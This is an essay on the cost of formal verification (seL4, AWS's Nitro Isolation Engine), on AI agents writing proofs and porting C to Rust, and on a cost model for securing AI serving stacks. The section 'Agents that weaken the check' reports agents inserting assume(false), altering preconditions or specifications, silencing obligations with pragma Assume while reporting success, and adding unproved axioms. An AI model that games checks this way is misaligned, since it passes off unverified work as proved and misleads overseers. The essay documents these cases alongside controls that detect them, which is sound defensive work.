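The largest figure comes from *Proof Statistics*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's own page, which also describes all 200,000 lines of proof as manually written. Heiser corrects this in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a 2025 post on his blog, microkerneldude. He writes that tools generated some of the proofs and people wrote 165,000 lines.

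Heiser's earlier microkerneldude post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the cost of designing, writing and proving seL4 at less than $400 per line of code, excluding the one-off work on tools. For 8,700 lines, that is at most $3.5 million. The work took 13.5 person-years (11 for the proof and 2.5 for the rest), so this comes to about $260,000 per person-year, a plausible full cost for an expert. Adding the 9 person-years spent on tools at the same rate would raise the cost to about $670 per line. seL4's tools are now open source, so the lower figure is fairer for a team that can reuse them, and the higher one for a team that has to build its own.

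Heiser also reports that Pistachio, an unverified kernel built in similar conditions, cost a half to a third as much. Klein and colleagues instead describe seL4 as about five times as expensive as good conventional engineering. Figures in the 2010 paper support either ratio. Excluding the tools, seL4 took 13.5 person-years, 2.3 times Pistachio's roughly 6. Including them, it took 22.5, which is 5.6 times the 4 person-years that a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of its size. For kernels that need a high-assurance certificate, Heiser cites an estimate from the vendor Green Hills of about $1,000 per line. seL4 looks cheap by that standard, but few AI companies would otherwise pay for such a certificate.

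While proving the C code, the team found 144 bugs that testing and early use had missed, many of them serious enough to crash the kernel or create a vulnerability. The proof linking the two specifications led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them for bugs in the design. In total, the team found about 394 flaws in 11 person-years, or about six working days of effort per flaw. Further testing would have caught some of them with less effort, so this figure overstates the proof's advantage.

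### The cost of changing proved code

The 2010 paper gives three examples of what changes cost:

| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| a system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | under one person-week |
| interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 37% more prototype code, 12% of the old code modified | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| a faster way to reply to messages | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

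The third change was small but violated rules that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Local optimisations took little effort to verify again, roughly in proportion to their size.

If each of vLLM's 7,500 commits a year required one person-week of proof repair, the repairs would take more than 140 people working full time. A team could therefore maintain a full proof only for a part of the server that rarely changes.

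### Why size matters more than it seems

Klein and colleagues looked for ways to predict the cost of a proof. In seL4, the length of a function's specification grew in proportion to its code, and effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved, measured by the number of definitions the statement involved. Roughly, if S is the size of the specification and c is a constant,

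effort ≈ c · S²

Suppose a 1,000-line specification takes 2 person-years to prove. A 2,000-line specification would then take 8, and a 10,000-line one would take 200. Quadratic growth makes intuitive sense because each operation has to preserve every rule about the system's data, and a larger system has more operations and more rules.

Dividing a system into k independent modules of equal size reduces the effort to

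k · c · (S / k)² = c · S² / k

Ten modules of 1,000 lines would take 20 person-years instead of 200. Real savings would be smaller, because engineers also have to specify how the modules interact and prove that they work together. Heiser doubts that seL4 could benefit much, since almost every part of the kernel depends on the others.

The evidence for the square law has gaps. The researchers measured individual lemmas rather than whole specifications, and the fit was often much weaker unless they excluded definitions the proof never used. The constant c varied widely between projects. Another group examined about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs and found that only about 50 fitted the law well, though software verification was prominent among those 50. No comparable study covers automatic verifiers such as Verus.

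Even so, whether effort grows linearly or quadratically determines which projects are worth considering. PyTorch has 2.4 million lines, 282 times the usual figure for seL4. At seL4's rate, a proof would take 3,100 person-years if effort grew linearly, and almost 900,000 if it grew quadratically with no division into modules. A hand-written proof of PyTorch would be infeasible at either figure, though neither is a forecast.

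### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Papers on verified systems often report lines of proof per line of code, as the Verus developers do. Heiser calls this measure meaningless and explains why with a sorting function. A weak specification might require only that the output be in increasing order and as long as the input. A function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the length of the input, would satisfy it. Requiring every output number to occur in the input rules that out, but the function could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A complete specification also has to require that each number occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so a low ratio may reflect a weak specification.

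Heiser therefore compares proof size with specification size. The table gives sizes in thousands of lines, and its last column divides the proof's size by the square of the specification's size, following the quadratic law.

| System | Proof method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof / code | Proof / specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
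| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| unnamed Verus system | automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

By the usual ratio, seL4's proof took three times as much effort as SeKVM's, but the two are close after adjusting for the size of the specifications. Automatic provers still required less effort than either, by a factor of about 2.5 to 4. Heiser estimates a factor of five from lines fitted to his graph, but he doubts that automatic tools will soon handle a system as complex as seL4.

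His argument against the ratio is sound, though he helped create the system that scores worst on it. His alternative is less well supported, because it depends on a law that researchers have tested only on interactive proofs, and because a line of specification may express much more in one language than in another.

### seL4 on an AI server

Several gaps make seL4 a poor fit for an AI server as of 2026. Its proofs cover only one processor core, while AWS's latest server chip, the Graviton5, has 192. Work on verifying a multicore version is under way. The newer scheduling controls, which can limit how much processor time a program uses, are also unverified. An operator would need these controls to stop one tenant from starving another of processor time. Heiser expects their proof in 2027.

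seL4 also comes without drivers, and there is no verified driver for the GPUs that run large models. One of Heiser's example systems, a shop till, uses an unmodified Linux graphics driver inside a virtual machine. An AI server would probably have to do the same with NVIDIA's driver, which runs slower than a native one and adds all of Linux to the code that the GPU's users must trust.

The need for expertise is a further obstacle. Heiser reports that most successful deployments involved either seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of his university. The deployments include autonomous aircraft, national security systems, an aircraft communication system and electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with a model launched in 2024. These products have long lives and fairly fixed software, unlike an inference server.

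LionsOS, an open-source framework from Heiser's group, makes seL4 easier to use. A developer assembles a system from small modules, most under 500 lines, and seL4 isolates each one. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Because the modules are small and interact only through fixed channels, automatic tools may be able to verify them separately, and the group expects to finish a comprehensive proof in 2027. The framework fixes the modules and their connections before the system starts, so it suits a car or a network appliance better than a cloud host where tenants come and go.

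### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The closest commercial equivalent for a cloud is AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component that AWS has put into production. Researchers had already verified SeKVM, a hypervisor for multicore machines, which Columbia Engineering (2021) presented as the first system with a mathematical proof of the security of virtual machines in the cloud.

AWS's existing hypervisor, introduced in 2017, isolated virtual machines but also contained drivers and business logic, and it was not designed for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers therefore moved the isolation logic into a new, smaller program, the isolation engine. The old hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access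 their memory or registers directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust without features that are hard to reason about. They gave each operation a contract and used Isabelle to prove that the code always finishes and meets its contract. For example, if the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, it must return the error "already on" and change nothing else. Separate proofs with other tools, including Verus, cover the locks that let several cores run the engine at once.

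The confidentiality proof uses a property called noninterference. If two states of the machine look identical to an observer, such as one tenant, but differ in another tenant's private data, they must still look identical to that observer after any step, apart from information the specification deliberately releases. The proof would fail if changing a private value from 0 to 1 could otherwise change what the observer sees.

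AWS announced the engine in December 2025 with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and it had 330,000 by its general release in 2026. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that, when checking the proof, a laptop could process a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utilities and part of the error handling as proved. Management of PCI devices and of the virtual interrupt controller is still to be proved. This gap matters for AI serving because data-centre GPUs usually connect to the host as PCI devices. The engine also runs only on Graviton5 instances, which use general-purpose processors. Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026) recommends the wider Nitro system for language-model inference, but that doesn't establish that the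 proof extends to GPU instances. A separate AWS product that puts each container in its own small virtual machine doesn't support direct GPU access, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

The engine's proofs assume that the Rust compiler is correct, whereas seL4's proofs cover the compiled binary. Saidi, an AWS vice president, writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the company plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until that happens, customers have to rely on AWS's account of what it proved.

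AWS has not published the engine's size in lines of code or the effort it took. If its engineers wrote proofs at the seL4 team's rate of 165,000 lines in 11 person-years, 330,000 lines would have taken 22 person-years. This estimate is very rough because the 330,000 lines include specifications and AWS had better automation. Another AWS project suggests that proof may be only part of the effort. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes a four-year project to replace the engine that decides whether AWS requests are permitted. Specification, proof and coding together took a third of the effort, compilation took another third, and testing and validation took the rest. The new engine also runs three times as fast as the old one, which saves computing time.

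### Confining unproved code

A small proved layer can limit the damage from a much larger unproved program. In a US military research programme, Boeing's Little Bird helicopter ran Linux in a virtual machine on seL4, with flight-critical software outside that virtual machine. Klein and colleagues report that professional attackers started with full control of the Linux machine but could not break out or affect the rest of the system. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the test vehicles. One failed attack is limited evidence, but it tested the whole configuration, including assumptions the proof doesn't cover.

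An AI server could use the same arrangement. One virtual machine would contain the web front end, a second the video decoder, and a third the inference engine with NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. The IOMMU would confine the GPU to the third machine's memory. An attacker who took over the decoder could send the engine a malformed image but could not read the engine's memory. The engine would still have to check the image, because the proved layer controls which virtual machines may send messages but does not check that the contents are safe.

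This layer offers no protection inside a compartment. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises treating an enclave, a type of isolated virtual machine, as completely compromised if any component inside it is. The inference engine's compartment contains the weights and every tenant's KV cache, so a pickle flaw in the engine would expose all of them even if the hypervisor were perfect. An operator can move signing keys and stored customer records elsewhere, but the weights and cache have to stay because the engine needs them to generate text. Separating tenants would require either one engine per tenant, which takes more GPUs, or correct bookkeeping inside a shared engine.

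## Trials of AI agents that write proofs and port code

The proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, and people wrote most of it by hand. AI agents can now write much of this kind of proof. A proof checker examines every proof the same way, whether a person or an agent wrote it, so nobody has to trust the agent.

### The loop between agent and checker

An agent here is a language model that can edit files and run programs. To verify a function such as the KV cache allocator's `release`, it works in a loop:

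1. The agent receives the function and its specification, which a person has usually written.
2. It writes a proof, or the code and the proof together.
3. A checker such as Verus, GNATprove or Isabelle accepts the result or returns an error. The error identifies what the checker could not prove and sometimes includes a counterexample.
4. The agent revises its work and tries again until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

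A wrong proof can't pass step 3 unless the checker has a bug. The checker can't check the specification itself, because it has nothing to compare it with. It does expose false statements in a specification, because they have no valid proof. For example, one lemma in the Atmosphere kernel stated that removing the first item of a list leaves no other copy of that item. Yang and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to prove this, tried the list [1, 1], and concluded that the lemma needed to exclude duplicates. But faulty code can still satisfy a specification that requires too little or consistently describes the wrong behaviour.

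### Proving single functions

The Atmosphere lemma came from a larger study of proofs in Verus. Yang and colleagues took 849 functions from eight verified Rust projects, removed the proofs and kept the code and specifications. Sonnet 4.5, running in an ordinary coding agent, proved 81% of them. Each task took 7.2 minutes and cost $5.61 on average, so the whole benchmark cost about $4,800. The table shows some of the projects.

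| Project | Tasks | Proved | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vest, a parser library | 22 | 100% | 2.4 | $1.50 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 90% | 5.2 | $3.81 |
| Atmosphere kernel | 157 | 83% | 8.3 | $7.15 |
| NRKernel page table | 204 | 74% | 8.9 | $6.35 |
| Anvil, a Kubernetes controller | 63 | 37% | 12.5 | $12.31 |

Sonnet could not have memorised the Atmosphere proofs, because Atmosphere's developers had not yet published them. The 90% score for the allocator is inflated because the benchmark leaves out proofs that use Verus's special features for unsafe pointers and for some concurrent code. Many of the Anvil proofs need an invariant stronger than the claim being proved, and Sonnet often failed to find one. Sonnet is a 2025 model, so current models would probably score higher.

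Sonnet also completed the proofs for 33 of 35 Atmosphere tasks that the kernel's developers had not finished, after correcting five of the specifications. The developers had already written part of the proof for 17 of these tasks. Sonnet completed 16 of them when it could see that work but only 6 when it started from scratch, so expert guidance still made a large difference.

In a live project, a proof has to pass the checker and be accepted by the maintainers. Liu and colleagues' AI system proved 23 previously unverified functions in the CortenMM memory manager, and the developers accepted all the proofs. On a benchmark of 166 tasks from the same module, the system proved 52. Without the system's index of the project's definitions and lemmas, the same model proved only 5.

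He, Li and colleagues (*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, 2026) trained a small model to suggest the next step in proofs for seL4. Isabelle runs up to 128 suggestions at a time, other tools discard any that lead to a false goal, and the search continues from the most promising results. The system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems, versus 40.3% for Isabelle's standard automation. But most of these theorems had short proofs. The theorems it proved accounted for 36.2% of the human-written proof lines, and it proved only about 20% of theorems whose original proofs exceeded ten lines.

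He and colleagues also report a 79.8% saving in expert effort, but no experts took part in that test. The researchers gave the system the first part of an existing proof and credited it with the rest. If it needed the first 30% of the lines, for example, the saving was 70%. Theorems it proved without help contribute 77.6 percentage points of the average, so partial proofs add only about 2. Each theorem also counts equally, whether its proof takes one line or fifty. The 36.2% is therefore a better guide to the work saved.

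Small models may also make proofs cheaper. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.9 million synthetic Verus programs. The model proved 49% of tasks from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues at 2% of the cost of Sonnet 4.5, which proved 54% under the same conditions.

### Proving whole programs

In these benchmarks, someone has already divided each program into functions whose specifications fit together, which is a large part of the work. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 multi-file projects in Lean, another proof assistant, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and every agent failed on the same 10. The main difficulty was organising a whole project, rather than proving individual statements.

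*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger collection of security software in SPARK. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The collection's 77,700 lines include cryptography, a VPN, and a chat client with its own version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Agents wrote all the code except one hash map, while a human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results.

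Most of the collection is proved only to be free of run-time errors, which is SPARK's Silver level. Full functional proofs cover the hash map and some of the simpler cryptography, such as AES encryption. None of the network protocols has a proof that it behaves correctly or keeps data secret.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than doing comparable work by hand, but calls the comparison "illustrative only". It is based on a single component, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a similar version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent needed about six hours of supervision, which is 40 times less. Counting the time spent on review and on writing reusable instructions for the agent lowers the ratio to about 20.

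The strongest result is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching at MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework. The proof covers the compiled binary, several processor cores running at once, interrupts, start-up code and power failures. It shows, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages.

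If both authors worked full time for all 102 days, the project took about 0.56 person-years. That is about 1/20 of the human time spent on the seL4 proof, or 1/36 if seL4's tools are included. The two proofs aren't equivalent, though. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware and concurrency, but unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, it does not show that one process can't learn another's data, which is the property an AI server with several tenants would need most.

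The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. Proof length matters much less when people don't have to write or read the proof, although long proofs still take time to check. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One could make a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier process after a new program had started.

### Mistakes that passed every proof

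Philipp's collection contained errors that no proof obligation covered. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)

The agent put X before H when deriving the keys. GNATprove accepted the code because nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange with a server also worked because it didn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, the standard implementation. If the agent's code had been running at both ends, both would have made the same mistake and the test would have passed, so the test needed a program that someone else had written.

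For FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoder that always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs passed for all versions, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest. Only the test values for the larger versions revealed the error.

A theorem can also assume away the problem it is supposed to address. One xv6 theorem stated that the file system survives a crash, but assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this flaw in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich missed it until they asked an agent whether all the open projects were complete.

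The same kinds of mistake could occur in an AI serving stack. A proof that the KV cache never mixes two tenants' blocks would not show that tenants are isolated if its specification gave every request the same tenant number. A simple test with two real customers' accounts would catch that error, so teams still need ordinary tests after a proof succeeds.

### Agents that weaken the check

An agent that can't find a proof sometimes makes the task easier. In Verus, adding the line `assume(false)` makes any proof pass. Without a tool to detect forbidden changes, Sonnet 4 broke the rules in 14% of the tasks set by Yang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 in 7% and GPT-5 in 2%. The models assumed the result in some attempts and changed the function's preconditions or postconditions in others. When the researchers let the models run a program that reported such changes, the rate fell below 1.5% for every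 model.

An agent blocked from one way of avoiding a proof can find another. Philipp's agent silenced failing proof obligations in SPARK with `pragma Assume` and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from proof in many places. Banning exclusions automatically wasn't practical, because some code, such as network access, legitimately belongs outside the proof. An agent working on xv6 changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised.

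Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a later system with stronger controls:

- A person and separate agents review each specification. The system then blocks the agent that writes the code from editing it.
- A list records every unproved assumption and every trusted component. A tool compares the assumptions in the code with the list and fails the build if they differ.
- A separate agent repeats all the checks from a clean copy, so the first agent's claim of success doesn't count.
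- The SMT solver has to supply a certificate with its answer, and a small verified program checks it.

Verus accepts a proof when its solver reports that no counterexample exists, but solvers have bugs, so that report can be wrong. A certificate lists the reasoning step by step so that a checker can confirm it. For example, suppose the solver reports that these four conditions can't all hold: x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y. If x is false, the first condition requires y to be true and the second requires y to be false, so x must be true. But then the third requires y to be true and the fourth requires y to be false. The checker only has to follow these steps, not search for them, so it can be small enough to verify.

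The verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 solver queries in the project's 20 Rust packages. The work also uncovered wrong answers from Z3, Verus's solver. In tests with deliberate attacks, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the process had six gaps that let attacks through, which Philipp then fixed. A frozen specification can still be wrong, so these controls don't replace human review.

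Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced how much specification people have to review. Agents wrote specifications for hundreds of internal functions, but the final theorem describes only what the whole machine may do. If an internal specification is too weak to support that theorem, the final proof fails. The researchers also put each function's specification and proof in separate files, after agents had repeatedly changed specifications in shared files to make proofs easier.

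Even an agent that follows the rules may leave gaps in a proof. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both its neighbours. vLLM keeps its free cache blocks in a list of this kind. Over four rounds, the number of unproved assumptions fell from 75 to 11, but Claude could not remove the rest. Verus reported no errors, so a team that looked only at that message would have thought the proof was complete.

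### Translating C to Rust

A port doesn't need a new specification of what the program should do, because the old program can serve as one. That makes it a natural task for agents, but a high success rate can hide a poor translation. Both of these Rust lines reproduce a C program that writes to an array:

```rust
unsafe { *table.add(i) = value; }   // no bounds check
table[i] = value;                   // stops if i is out of range
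```

The first line compiles and passes every test the C version passes, but it keeps the original memory error. A useful trial must therefore measure how much unsafe code remains, as well as whether the program works and how fast it runs.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to automate translation from C to Rust through a programme called TRACTOR. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes two kinds of test from MIT Lincoln Laboratory: small C programs that each exercise particular language features, and larger projects that resemble real legacy software. The paper describes full automation as an aspiration and predicts that human judgement will remain essential.

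*Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a translator on 100 functions from Huawei's products and 107 from the Linux kernel. It reports that the translator produced more valid and safer Rust than competing methods did. But valid Rust can still behave differently from the original C, and translating single functions doesn't test the hardest decisions. In a whole program, a translator has to decide which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and that choice affects every function that uses that memory.

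Testers usually check that two versions are equivalent by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) applies this approach to AI translations, and Google used it for its AI-assisted port of giflib. For llama.cpp's model-file parser, the C and Rust versions should agree on every valid file but differ on a file that overflows the C buffer, which the Rust version should reject. Testers therefore have to separate intended differences from mistakes.

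Comparing a port's output with the original's is harder for GPU kernels. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, so a correct port may not give identical results. The test therefore has to allow small differences, which could hide an indexing error that changes only a few values. Requiring a port to match the original also preserves design flaws, such as SGLang's weight transfer without a key.

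### Which costs have fallen

Proofs have become much cheaper to write and repair. Any change to xv6's source alters addresses throughout the binary and breaks many proofs, but agents repaired them within several hours each time. vLLM's developers merge about 64 changes a day, so a team maintaining a similar proof of vLLM would probably have to repair it nightly rather than after every change. Porting should also become cheaper, although the translation studies above don't give a cost ratio comparable to Philipp's.

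Specifications still take expert time. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes using agents to write a small logic solver and prove it correct. This was considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but not faster than writing the program alone. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong several times. The agents also altered specifications, so every change needed careful review. This was one small project, and Spiwack discloses working for a consultancy that sells such expertise.

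The seL4 figures show why this limits the overall reduction in effort. The proof took 11 of the 13.5 person-years. If agents had cut the proof effort by a factor of 20, the total would have fallen to about 3 person-years, a factor of 4.4. Even eliminating the proof effort would have cut the total by only a factor of 5.4, unless the other work had also taken less effort. Agents can also write code, but people still have to decide what it should do.

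Hardware models still take a lot of work for a similar reason. The xv6 proof relies on the official model of RISC-V processors, and the work exposed a bug in that model that let one core restore a page-table entry another had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked their complete model against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, but such tests cover only the cases that someone tries. A comparable proof for a GPU driver would need a model of how the GPU and its firmware access memory. Agents could help write that model, but NVIDIA would have to confirm that it matches the chip.

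## A worked estimate of assurance per engineering dollar

Whether these cheaper proofs are worth paying for depends on how many flaws they remove and what other methods would cost. The model below compares five methods on a hypothetical serving stack. Its dollar amounts are illustrative, but some of the rankings hold even when the inputs change a lot.

### The model

For one component and one method,

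A = (N · r · q · L) / (C₀ + T · C₁)

- N is the expected number of exploitable flaws in the component.
- r is the share of those flaws that the method removes or makes harmless.
- q is the exposure, the chance that an attacker finds and uses any one flaw during the period.
- L is the loss when an attacker uses a flaw.
- C₀ is the cost of applying the method, C₁ the yearly cost of maintaining it, and T the number of years, here five.

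A method pays for itself if A is above 1.

The stack has a 10,000-line tenant isolation layer, a 100,000-line server core in C++ and 50,000 lines of CUDA. All of this code is five years old, and the team will add more. In the table, "measured" means someone observed the number on other software, "inferred" means it follows from such data, and "assumed" means it is a guess.

| Input | Value | Status |
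|---|---|---|
| Memory flaws in new C++ or CUDA | 1,000 per million lines | inferred from Android |
| Memory flaws in five-year-old code | 7.4 times fewer | inferred from Google's decay formula |
| Other flaws | 3 for every 7 memory flaws | inferred from the industry norm of 70% |
| Removed by a hardened build | 20% of memory flaws | assumed |
| Removed by Rust | 95% of memory flaws | inferred from Android |
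| Removed by proof of no run-time errors | all memory flaws | assumed |
| Removed by full proof | all memory flaws, 70% of others | assumed |
| Slowdown from a hardened build | 0.3%, left out of the sums | measured at Google |
| One engineer for a year | $260,000 | inferred from seL4 |
| Writing code | $75 a line | inferred from seL4 |
| Extra cost of Rust for new code | 20%, or $15 a line | assumed |
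| Hardened build over five years | 1 person-year for the core, 0.2 for the isolation layer | assumed |
| Proof of no run-time errors | $25 a line | assumed |
| Full proof | 11 person-years for 8,700 lines | measured for seL4 |
| Share of a proof to redo each year | 2% for the isolation layer, 10% elsewhere | assumed |
| New lines in five years | 1,000 isolation, 50,000 core, 25,000 CUDA | assumed |
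| Exposure (q) | 1% for isolation and core, 0.1% for CUDA | assumed |
| Loss (L) | $50 million for isolation, $5 million elsewhere | assumed |

Both kinds of proof include the cost of rewriting the code, because old C++ rarely suits a verifier.

### The C++ core and the effect of age

The core's 100,000 lines would contain 100 memory flaws at the density of new code. If five years of use and repair have cut that number by a factor of 7.4, about 14 remain. A Rust rewrite would remove 95% of them, or 12.9 flaws, for $7.5 million, which is 1.7 flaws per million dollars. The 50,000 new lines would add 50 memory flaws if the team wrote them in C++. Writing those lines in Rust would avoid 47.5 of these flaws for $750,000, or 63 per million dollars.

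| Method | Flaws removed | Cost | Flaws per $1 million | The same if the core were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust for new code only | 47.5 | $0.75 million | 63 | 63 |
| Hardened build | 12.7 | $0.26 million | 49 | 115 |
| Full Rust rewrite | 12.9 | $7.5 million | 1.7 | 13 |
| Proof of no run-time errors | 13.5 | $11 million | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Full proof, linear cost | 17.6 | $57 million | 0.3 | 2.3 |
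| Full proof, quadratic cost | 17.6 | $574 million | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Age changes only the order of the top two options, hardening and writing new code in Rust, and their order also depends on the guess that hardening stops 20% of memory flaws. A team can do both. Hardening then protects only the old core and stops 2.7 flaws, or 10 per million dollars, which is still six times the rate for a rewrite.

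The dispute over whether proof effort grows with the square of code size greatly affects the estimate for the core but hardly changes the one for the isolation layer. At seL4's rate, proving the core would take 126 person-years if effort grew in proportion to code size, and about 1,450 if it grew with the square. The isolation layer is close to seL4's size, so its two estimates are similar, at 12.6 and 14.5 person-years.

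### Small components with many users

The next table gives A, the dollars of expected loss avoided per dollar spent.

| Method | Isolation layer | C++ core | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust for new code only | 32 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Hardened build | 4.5 | 2.4 | – |
| Full Rust rewrite | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Proof of no run-time errors | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Full proof, linear cost | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
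| Full proof, quadratic cost | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

The CUDA returns are low because of one of the model's weakest inputs, the assumption that attackers rarely reach a faulty kernel. If exposure were the same as for the core, safer new kernels would return $3.20 per dollar instead of 32 cents.

Heiser argues that an effort like seL4's can be justified only for a highly reusable component. The model leads to the same conclusion. A full proof of the isolation layer costs $4.4 million and saves one operator about $0.9 million, so five similar operators sharing the layer would break even. But a Rust rewrite removes most of the same flaws for less money. The proof costs $3.6 million more than the rewrite and removes only 0.47 more flaws, so 16 operators would have to share it to justify the extra cost. NVIDIA's firmware and AWS's hypervisor easily have enough users, but most companies' own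 code doesn't.

But users of a shared component don't necessarily pay to verify it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the economics of proof, points out that all users of an open-source library would benefit from a proof, while the library's maintainers would bear most of the cost. Five operators might each wait for one of the others to pay.

### Proof labour 20 times cheaper

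Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that most software has not been proved correct because people expected bugs to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Proofs could become the less expensive option if AI writes them. The xv6 trial and one SPARK component suggest that agents reduce human effort by a factor of 20 or more. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a similar gain for part of a compiler. An agent wrote the 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand, but the agent had that earlier proof as a model.

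This table repeats the calculation with proof labour at a twentieth of its former cost and everything else unchanged. The figures are flaws removed per million dollars.

| Method | Isolation layer, before | Isolation layer, after | Core, before | Core, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Rust rewrite | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Proof of no run-time errors | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Full proof, linear cost | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
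| Full proof, quadratic cost | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

For the isolation layer, a full proof moves from last place to roughly equal with a rewrite. For the core, it does so only if cost grows linearly. Kleppmann's prediction therefore holds for small components, but for large ones it depends on a scaling law that nobody has tested on AI-written proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that cost grows quadratically and estimates 200 person-years for 100,000 lines, even with a tenfold speed-up. It acknowledges that this estimate extrapolates from a single project and excludes the cost of specifications.

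Using Rust for new code and hardening builds still provide much more assurance per dollar than any work on old code, because rewriting now makes up most of the cost of a proof. If agents cut the cost of porting a line from $75 to about $12, rewriting the old core in Rust would provide as much assurance per dollar as hardening it.

Proof looks best for a new isolation layer that the team has to write anyway. If written in Rust, the layer would still have about 0.5 memory flaws and 4.3 others, and a full proof would remove 3.5 of these. The proof returns 48 cents per dollar at the old price and $9.70 at the new one.

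### The specification objection

The usual objection is that the bottleneck is writing specifications rather than proofs. Kleppmann agrees that the challenge will move to specifications, but expects them to remain much easier to write than proofs by hand. The $9.70 return holds if $75 a line covers both the specification and the code. If experts needed another $50 a line to write and review the specification, it would make up 73% of the extra cost, as the objection suggests. The return would fall to $2.60, so the proof would still pay for itself.

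A poor specification also reduces the benefit. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) warns that a team whose proof fails just before a release may weaken the specification until the proof passes. Reviewers may miss this because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. If the proof then removed only 30% of the non-memory flaws instead of 70%, the return would drop to $1.30, barely enough to justify the work.

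The model omits some benefits. Jane Street, a trading firm, is interested in formal methods partly because strict checks give coding agents better feedback and reduce the work of verifying their code. A team that already spends heavily on reviewing AI-written code might recover much of the cost of a proof by spending less on review.

### Attackers who find flaws faster

If AI makes attackers ten times more likely to find and use each flaw, q rises tenfold and so does every value of A. The order of methods within a component stays the same, but more of them return more than they cost. Even at the old price, a full proof of the isolation layer would return $2 per dollar. A rewrite of the core would return only 86 cents, so the higher q alone doesn't justify one here.

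The opposite happens if operators ignore losses that fall on their customers, which is why Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality. Writing new core code in Rust returns $3.20 per dollar spent when everyone's losses are counted, but an operator that bears a tenth of the loss would see a return of only 32 cents and might not do it.

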